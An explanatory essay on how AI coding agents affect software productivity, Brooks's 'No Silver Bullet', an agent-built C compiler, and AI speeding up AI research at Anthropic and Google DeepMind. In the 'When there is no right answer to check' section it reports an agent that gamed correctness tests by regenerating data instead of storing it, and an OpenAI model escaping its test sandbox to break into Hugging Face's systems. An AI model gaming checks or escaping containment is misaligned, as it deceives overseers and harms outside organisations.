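A modest increase in code can cause a long wait for review if reviewers are already near capacity. Suppose a team opens nine pull requests a day and can review ten. If agents raise the number opened by 23 per cent, to about 11, the backlog grows by roughly one a day. After 20 working days, a new pull request waits about two days for review.

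Industry data support the same conclusion. *Vibe Coding* reports figures on 22,000 developers from Faros, another company that sells engineering analytics. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times as fast as individual output. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes 28 million automated build and test runs at CircleCI. Activity was high on developers' separate copies of the code, but throughput on the main version was flat or falling.

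Developers may even be shifting their time to the wrong tasks. A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, described in Scientific American, indicates that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less time reviewing contributions and managing projects. Some projects have also complained that poor AI-written submissions take up their main developers' time.

Code review can become a bottleneck even when the code isn't bad. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects needed no more follow-up work per line than people's. But it also found that pull requests from Copilot's agent took several human reviews each, and concluded that review capacity was becoming the bottleneck.

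In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers on other open-source projects before and after their projects began using agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same happened in projects without agents, so agents were probably not the cause.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that AI agents' pull requests were typically merged sooner than people's. Some of that speed came from skipping review. In May 2025, 34 per cent of the projects with agents' pull requests accepted all of them without review. By February 2026 this had fallen to 13 per cent, so the open-source projects may be moving closer to company practice.

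### More apps, but no more use

App stores show whether new software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The monthly number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but recovered from about 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 in 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no such increase.

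Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google were roughly level between 2024 and 2025, while Chrome's continued to fall. The share of new apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

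The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, but they rule out the possibility that the new apps gave users a better choice. That conclusion seems too strong, because if the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, a third more apps would reach ten ratings than before.

App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use. If a payroll clerk had an agent write a program for the overtime rule in the earlier example, the program could save hours every month without appearing in any of these figures.

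### How well the results apply to late 2026

Only METR's experiments and the early Copilot trials assigned AI at random. The larger studies compare people or companies that chose to adopt AI with others, and their checks can't remove every difference between the two groups.

Studies of coding assistants measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes across the research, while a typical study used five. It concluded that the assistants can help, but that no simple answer holds in every setting.

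A bigger problem is that the models improved faster than researchers could publish. The company data end in March 2026 and the Microsoft data in April, and most people in the GitHub study adopted agents in 2025. Among the earliest Claude Code users in that study, the increase in commits had levelled off by autumn 2025, then grew sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Later models may well have raised output further, but a larger increase in commits might not bring a similar increase in releases.

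Companies may also need time to change how they work. *Beyond the copilot* (Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues, 2026), an article from the consultancy McKinsey, reports that some organisations doubled productivity across large parts of their teams, while others saw little benefit or lost productivity. The successful ones had redesigned their processes and roles and built ways to check work faster. McKinsey sells advice on such changes, but the pattern fits the model, in which the gain depends on whether people move their time to the later stages.

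Agents could also do much of the reviewing, as *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes, with humans still approving high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. In the equal-weights illustration, a 180 per cent rise in AI-side output raised final output by 24 per cent. If agents also let people get through twice as much work at the later stage, final output would rise by 127 per cent instead, provided that the faster reviews caught as many faults.

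## Can AI do the specification, design and testing that Brooks called essential?

AI can already do much of this work when a new program resembles existing ones and there is a way to check whether it behaves correctly. In February 2026, for example, a team of AI agents wrote a C compiler that could build Linux. The evidence is much weaker for software whose users don't yet know what they want, which is where Brooks thought the hardest work lay.

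### What is left for people to do

James Bennett (2026), in *Let's talk about LLMs*, argues that language models mostly remove accidental work, and that little of it was left. In many established kinds of programming, he would be surprised if removing all the remaining accidental work even doubled productivity. Rails, a toolkit for building websites, could already generate the skeleton of an application twenty years ago. Bennett, who builds web applications, spends most of his time finding out what people want, writing specifications, dividing up the work and getting feedback on prototypes.

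He also cites a scheduling rule from *The Mythical Man-Month* that allots a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. On a 100-hour project, a tool that did all the coding would save 17 hours, making the project 1.2 times as fast. If the tool also did all the testing, 33 hours of planning would remain, a threefold gain. For a tenfold gain, people would also have to cut planning to 10 hours. The limit therefore depends on how much planning and testing AI can take over, while Bennett's argument is mostly about how fast AI writes code.

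Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that the better AI gets at generating software, the more it depends on people to write correct and complete specifications. An experienced developer who notices two contradictory requirements will ask about them, but an AI system may build one reading into the code, tests and documentation. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, similarly argues that AI reduces the work of writing routine code, translating between languages and fixing local faults, but that people still have to understand what stakeholders want and weigh designs. De La Cruz analysed research papers together with talks, essays and posts by prominent people in the field, so the study is partly a record of expert opinion. Jorge Arango, in *After forty years still no silver bullet* (2026), agrees that language models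 can't replace human judgement, but adds "at least not yet".

One result that Sirqueira and Faciroli cite could support the opposite conclusion. In a test on regulatory compliance, GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41 to 81 per cent when it received whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. The improvement came from added context and didn't require anyone to write a better specification. An agent that can search a company's files might find much of that context itself.

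The opposing view is that AI now does part of the work Brooks called essential. Agents propose designs, write tests, build trial versions and ask users what they meant, so they do more than express decisions people have already made.

*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this view a theoretical basis. It argues that programmers divide software into modules largely because a person can keep only about seven things in mind at once. An AI model can take in far more code at a time, so some of the difficulty of design may come from the limits of human memory rather than from the software. Wang and colleagues still agree with Brooks that nobody can remove a system's essential complexity. But his limit on productivity is about human hours, and essential complexity need not take up anyone's time if an AI system can handle it.

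### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the C compiler project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000, or 20 cents a line. The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It can also compile several large open-source programs and Doom.

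No agent was in charge. Each one usually picked the next obvious problem, claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder, and merged its changes with the others'. Carlini specified parts of the design, such as an intermediate form that allows several rounds of optimisation, but left the details to the agents. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, explaining that the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were wrong.

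Linux caused trouble because compiling it is one huge task. All the agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the resulting system worked, the fault lay in other files. If it failed, the script could narrow down the fault by switching some of the selected files to GCC and trying again. The agents could then work on different faults in different files.

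People had therefore done much of the essential work before the project began:

| Part of the work | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Specification | The C standard, existing test suites and GCC's behaviour |
| Design | A few requirements from Carlini, with the rest from the agents |
| Testing | Existing test suites and Carlini's scripts, which the agents ran |

People spent decades settling what a C compiler should do, and Carlini could reuse nearly all of that work. For almost any C program, he could find the right behaviour by compiling it with GCC, whereas the FORTRAN team had nothing comparable to copy.

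The project therefore resembles reuse, which Brooks agreed could reduce essential work. But the agents rebuilt a familiar kind of program in another language instead of using a finished component. A human team doing the same would have had to work through most of the concepts again.

The agents' compiler was not a replacement for GCC. With all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none. Its assembler and linker were unfinished, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. It also needed GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own output exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke working code.

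Carlini had given the same task to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so its weaknesses are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

### What compiler experts thought of it

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler's source code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and found a coherent, conventional design that a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept the whole system consistent, but saw nothing new in it. Several choices seemed designed to pass the tests rather than to handle C in general. He thinks AI does well when success is easy to measure, but points out that there are no tests for ideas that do not exist yet.

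Derek Jones, who has written several commercial compilers, examined the compiler for *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). It handled many obscure features of C, but it also accepted programs that the C standard requires a compiler to reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice in the same place. Jones noted that Carlini could have added a free test suite for these rules. The standard was clear, but the agents missed requirements that their tests didn't cover.

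Jones also found that one optimisation in the source had no effect in the few cases he tried. It was meant to avoid repeating the same calculation, something the 1957 FORTRAN compiler could already do.

John Regehr's research group builds tools that test compilers with random programs. In an early trial of two of these tools, the new compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr (2026) examined how serious the problems were, and many were simple mistakes in implementing C's rules. For example, C's unsigned numbers can't be negative, so −8 should wrap around to 4,294,967,288 in 32 bits, but the compiler could treat it as −8.

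Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked another agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, to fix the compiler. The agent got no other guidance, though it could compare results with GCC and LLVM. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 random programs from each tool revealed no more mistranslations.

The design was therefore more general than Lattner had feared, at least for the parts of C that these tools cover. But the agent again got the right answers from other compilers. It went badly wrong on one failing program whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, and Regehr had to notice this and discard its changes.

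### When there is no right answer to check

Most business software has no equivalent of GCC. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated the values when the tests read them. Nobody had written down the requirement that the program store users' data.

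Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can be sure that a list of requirements is complete. People often find it easier to recognise a bad result than to state the rule it breaks. They also change their minds as they use the software. For example, a manager might not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid the first one. Finally, nobody can judge every possible situation beforehand.

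These reasons apply equally to software that people write. They imply that someone has to keep consulting users, but not that an AI system would do this worse than a human analyst. Krentsel and colleagues attribute the human advantage to common sense and local knowledge. An experienced programmer would probably have rejected a fast storage program that stored nothing.

Much of that local knowledge exists only in people's heads. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a program in a semiconductor plant that collected measurements for its own use. When its developer changed what it collected, other teams complained because their programs relied on the same data. An agent that read only the measuring program's code would not have found those other programs.

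Shaw also reports on several 2026 studies that used AI to work out a system's design from its code. The AI mostly identified the modules and their connections, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions behind them. A new employee might also fail if nobody had recorded the reasons for the design. Agents may leave better records than people do, since each of the 32 source directories in Claude's compiler has a design document, with an average length of 560 lines.

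Standard tests of coding agents provide little evidence of how well the agents handle vague tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, but its designers removed tasks with vague descriptions. Even so, Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit in which 7.8 per cent of the solutions that the benchmark counted as correct failed the original developers' own tests.

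Larger projects have failed in similar ways. The internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for websites, and had other agents review the work. According to Bennett, the first public version couldn't run the default Next.js application and had security flaws. The team had copied existing tests only for the features it chose to support, which left out a test of what happens when a file that runs before each page request is missing a required part.

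The most serious case came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Krentsel and colleagues note that the model was rewarded for finding solutions but not told that it had to work them out inside the test environment. In 3 of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models reached other organisations' real systems through a badly configured environment and treated them as part of the exercise. Such failures were rare, but stronger technical ability would not have prevented them.

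AI can still make it much quicker to find out what users want. Graham Lee points out in *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* (2025) that a programmer can describe a program, see an agent build the wrong thing, and correct the description straight away. Brooks recommended prototypes for this purpose.

Suppose a client needs to try five versions before settling on what to build. If each version takes ten days to build and one day to try, the process takes 55 days. If an agent can build each version in a day, the process takes ten days. Finding the requirements is essential work, but 50 of the original 55 days were for building, which a tool can speed up. The client still needs five days to try the versions, unless the agent can reduce the number of versions by asking better questions.

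### Cheaper proofs

AI weakens one of Brooks's main objections to program verification, that proofs take too much work. A proof checker is a program that checks each step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. An AI system can write proofs and submit them to the checker until one passes, without anyone having to read the failures. People then need to read only the proved statement and the definitions it uses. If the checker is sound, this also deals with Brooks's smaller worry that proofs can contain mistakes.

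Before AI wrote proofs, people had verified a few substantial systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system. If AI does most of the work, verification may become worthwhile for a lot of ordinary software too. Krentsel and colleagues recommend agent-written proofs where the risk justifies their cost.

Brooks's other main objection, that a proof can't show whether the specification is right, still holds. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and returns to 0 after 255, so that 200 + 100 gives 44. One short rule covers all 65,536 possible pairs of numbers, and a proof can show that the circuit always follows it. The proof wouldn't show whether the circuit works when it gets hot, because the rule doesn't cover temperature. There is also no such rule for how large a refund a company should allow without a manager's approval.

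Proofs can improve reliability only up to a limit, like the one Brooks calculated for productivity. They could reduce a program's faults tenfold if 90 per cent of those faults are failures to follow its specification, but only by half if half the faults are in the specification itself. Brooks thought most serious errors were conceptual. Some conceptual errors are design mistakes, though, and a proof would catch those that made the program break its specification.

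Agents can also help find gaps in a specification, for example by looking for programs that satisfy it but defeat its purpose. Krentsel and colleagues warn that adding more agents to review the same documents gives no new evidence of what users want.

### Which of Brooks's four difficulties AI eases

AI probably helps most with conformity, the need to follow other people's rules. C has many such rules. Regehr quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on software that reads and analyses C programs, and was still fixing errors in it a year later. Carlini's agents wrote a whole compiler in two weeks, although it also contained errors. AI helps much less when nobody has written the rules down, as in the semiconductor plant.

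It is harder to judge how much AI helps with complexity. *Agentic Software* (2026) counts the possible patterns of interaction in a system where any two parts may or may not affect each other. Five parts form 10 pairs, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns. Ten parts form 45 pairs, which gives about 35 trillion. An eleventh part adds ten more pairs and so multiplies the number of patterns by 1,024. By this measure, if an AI system could consider a thousand times as many patterns as a person, it could handle only about one more part.

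That measure is far too pessimistic, because programmers design systems so that most parts don't affect each other. An AI model's larger capacity should therefore help with real systems. But Carlini's agents still had trouble with size, as IBM's programmers had on OS/360.

Software also has to keep changing, and AI makes many changes easier. Lattner expects AI to take over much of the work of rewriting programs and moving them to new systems. But tax laws will still change and users will still want more, and people may ask for more changes if each one takes less work. Lattner wonders who will maintain the extra software.

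AI's effect on invisibility, Brooks's fourth difficulty, is mixed. A client who can't read a design can now try a working version, and a programmer can ask an agent to explain unfamiliar code. But people may stop looking at the code. Regehr could see that the repaired compiler passed his tests, but he didn't know whether the repairs were good in any other sense and didn't want to study the code to find out.

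### What would count as a silver bullet

AI may already have met Brooks's test of a tenfold gain in productivity on one task, writing the C compiler. Carlini says the compiler cost a fraction of what he would have needed to write it himself, and a tenfold saving seems likely, though the compiler was much less capable than GCC. But Brooks always accepted exceptions, such as generators for sorting programs. To refute him, AI would have to bring a similar gain across ordinary software.

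A convincing test would start with clients who have a problem but no specification. Researchers would randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without AI. They would count everyone's hours, including clients' and reviewers', until the clients accepted the software and for at least a year of changes afterward. If the teams without AI needed 1,000 hours per project, the teams with AI would have to deliver equally good software in 100. AI would also count as a silver bullet for reliability if it reduced serious faults tenfold for the same effort.

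Such a trial would be hard to run because many developers now refuse to work without AI. It would also leave open whether models, agents and testing tools together count as a single development.

Bennett thinks a silver bullet would have to reduce essential difficulty and make much of today's skill in writing instructions for AI unnecessary. Brooks's definition requires neither, because any tool that brings a tenfold gain counts. But Bennett's version would be easier to recognise. With such a tool, a payroll clerk could say that someone's pay looked wrong, and the AI system would find the union agreement, notice the missing call-back rule, and ask which shifts the rule should cover.

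## What changes when a programming tool helps to write its successor?

A coding agent can suggest improvements to its successor, which a compiler can't do, so the cycle of each version helping to build the next doesn't have to stop at a fixed point. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much of the work agents take over and how much harder each new improvement is to find. Among AI laboratories, Anthropic seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

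### Two loops

When GCC's developers build a new version, the old version translates their source code. All the ideas in the new version come from the developers, and the old binary affects only how long the translation takes.

An AI model also comes from a kind of translation. Its developers write training software and collect data, and a training run turns these into the long list of numbers that makes up the model. A coding agent combines a model with ordinary software that lets the model edit files and run commands.

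An agent can therefore work on the software that will train the next agent. Suppose its developers ask it to make training faster. It might notice that the chips sit idle while they wait for data, and write code that loads the data earlier. It could then train one small model with the change and one without. If the change saved time, the agent could propose it to the developers, who might never have thought of it.

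This loop is slower than a compiler's, because training a leading model can take months. It is also harder to check. GCC's build tools can compare the last two stages byte for byte, but a new model is supposed to differ from the old one. Developers have to test whether the new model is better, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

### When the second loop accelerates

Brooks's formula also applies to the work of producing the next version of a tool. If the tool can do half of that work ten times as fast as a person, the next version arrives about 1.8 times as fast. If it can do 99 per cent of the work at that speed, the next version arrives about nine times as fast. Making the tool a hundred times as fast as a person raises the first gain only to about 2.0, but the second to about 50.

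In 2024, researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* considered what would happen if AI agents could pass certain tests of research skill. Some described their work in ways that suggested such agents might automate half of their hours, which would at most double their pace. Two were more sceptical, because research problems are more open-ended than those in the tests.

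The share may also rise as the tool improves. Suppose the first version takes 12 months without any help, and each version is ten times as fast as the last at the work it can do. The table shows how many months each version takes under three assumptions:

| Version | Speed of the tool that helps build it | Tool always does half the work | Tool's share rises | Share rises, but each version needs twice as much work |
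|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tool | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 times a person's | 6.6 | 6.6 (share 50%) | 13.2 |
| 3 | 100 times | 6.1 | 3.1 (75%) | 12.4 |
| 4 | 1,000 times | 6.0 | 1.5 (88%) | 12.1 |
| 5 | 10,000 times | 6.0 | 0.8 (94%) | 12.0 |

If the tool's share of the work stays at half, the pace doubles and then stops rising. If the tool takes over half of the remaining human work each time, each version takes about half as long as the one before. But if each version also needs twice as much work, a new version still takes about a year. The tool is very valuable even then, since the fifth version would take 16 years without it.

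Economists have begun to study whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 paper that models this question.

### AI that speeds up its own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a clear case of AI improving the software that trains AI. It needs a program and an automatic way to score that program. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, proposes changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each version. The best versions become the starting points for more changes.

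Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important routine for training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

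These gains are worth a lot of money to Google, but they do little to speed up the loop. It would take 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent to halve training time. The time saved for engineers may be more useful, since Google DeepMind said that optimising such routines took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the result. It is easy to time a training routine, but much harder to score a new idea about what to train a model to do. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, describes the system's uses across many fields. More uses make the system more valuable, but they speed up the loop only if they help to build the next model.

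### Google's code and Google's progress

Google DeepMind's figures show that AI's share of the code can differ greatly from its share of the work. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with about 75 per cent AI involvement rose from 44 per cent in April 2026 to 91 per cent in September.

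Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

Google DeepMind's progress did not speed up a great deal between April and September, as it should have if the share of code were the share in Brooks's formula. Writing code was evidently not what limited that progress. The 88 per cent figure doesn't measure the human share of the work either, because it counts changes rather than hours, and a person might spend five minutes on one change and two days on another.

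Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor behind its growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. He may have been describing newer models than the October report did, but both statements could be true even of the same period. In the last column of the table, for example, the tool does most of the work and the pace still doesn't rise.

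### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but said this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that the real gain was still large. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and studying the results, and every idea needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole week on the second kind and try twice as many ideas. Code output would then double, but it couldn't rise eightfold.

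An eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can replace some of the other work. For instance, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. Kwa concluded that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagreed.

The other possibility is that much of the extra code isn't worth much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that the quality of Anthropic's code would have to be much lower than before, even though good companies hold developers responsible for what they submit. But well-written code can still add little, for example if it produces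 a chart that nobody needed.

The gain in research output depends heavily on how well code can replace other work. If research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research. With the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub data, and equal weights for code and human work, the same increase in code raises research output by only 26 per cent. That estimate may be too low for a research laboratory, where a failed experiment can still be useful and needn't go through every stage of a software release.

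Surveys of Anthropic's staff haven't settled the matter. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in its own experiments that developers find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

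METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

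METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

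Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The published results also mostly concern tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

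The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has committed to a safety policy that sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

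### What better code does not supply

AI research needs computing power as well as code. Suppose a researcher takes a week to program an experiment that then runs for three weeks. An agent that programs ten times as fast cuts the total from 4 weeks to 3.1, so each experiment finishes only 1.3 times as fast. Agents could prepare many experiments at once, but a laboratory with enough chips to run ten at a time can complete only about 170 a year, however many the agents prepare.

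Better code can get more computation out of the same chips, as AlphaEvolve's did. Agents might also learn to get the same answer from a smaller experiment, or to avoid experiments that were likely to fail. But they can't produce more chips by writing code. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. METR found that computing power didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but the acceleration might not continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

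Some data also takes time to collect. A computer can check millions of practice answers in mathematics or programming, but a developer has to wait a year to learn whether an agent's software is still easy to maintain by then. Someone also has to decide what the next model should be good at, and whether a higher score reflects a better model or a flaw in the test. AI may take over more of these decisions, but it apparently hadn't by autumn 2026, at least at Google DeepMind, where 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person.

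### Whether the acceleration can last

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, described two views of AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers saw it as a sign that full automation was coming and could bring rapid acceleration. Others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools, which is close to Brooks's view of expert systems and automatic programming.

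METR's results at Anthropic moved many people toward the first view. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no strong sign of diminishing returns. This would be the most important finding for the loop, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. The acceleration also surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

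Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. As recently as February, Kwa had used a simple model to estimate that 99 per cent automation would arrive around 2032.

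These extrapolations assume that the rising-share column of the table applies. A doubling of the pace can't show that it does, because a tool that does half the work can also double the pace once, with no further gain. The remaining human work might be the hardest to automate, as the odd rules were for payroll generators, so going from 50 to 75 per cent of the work may take much longer than reaching 50 did. The next improvements may also be harder to find, and a year of data is too short to tell.

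Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI writing code. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One idea of this kind can raise the pace for a year or two without creating a feedback loop.

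Another year should show more clearly whether the share of work that AI can do is still rising. If it has stopped rising, Anthropic's pace should level off at around twice the old rate, even as its agents get faster. If it keeps rising and improvements don't become much harder to find, the pace should be well above that. This may be difficult to measure, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.
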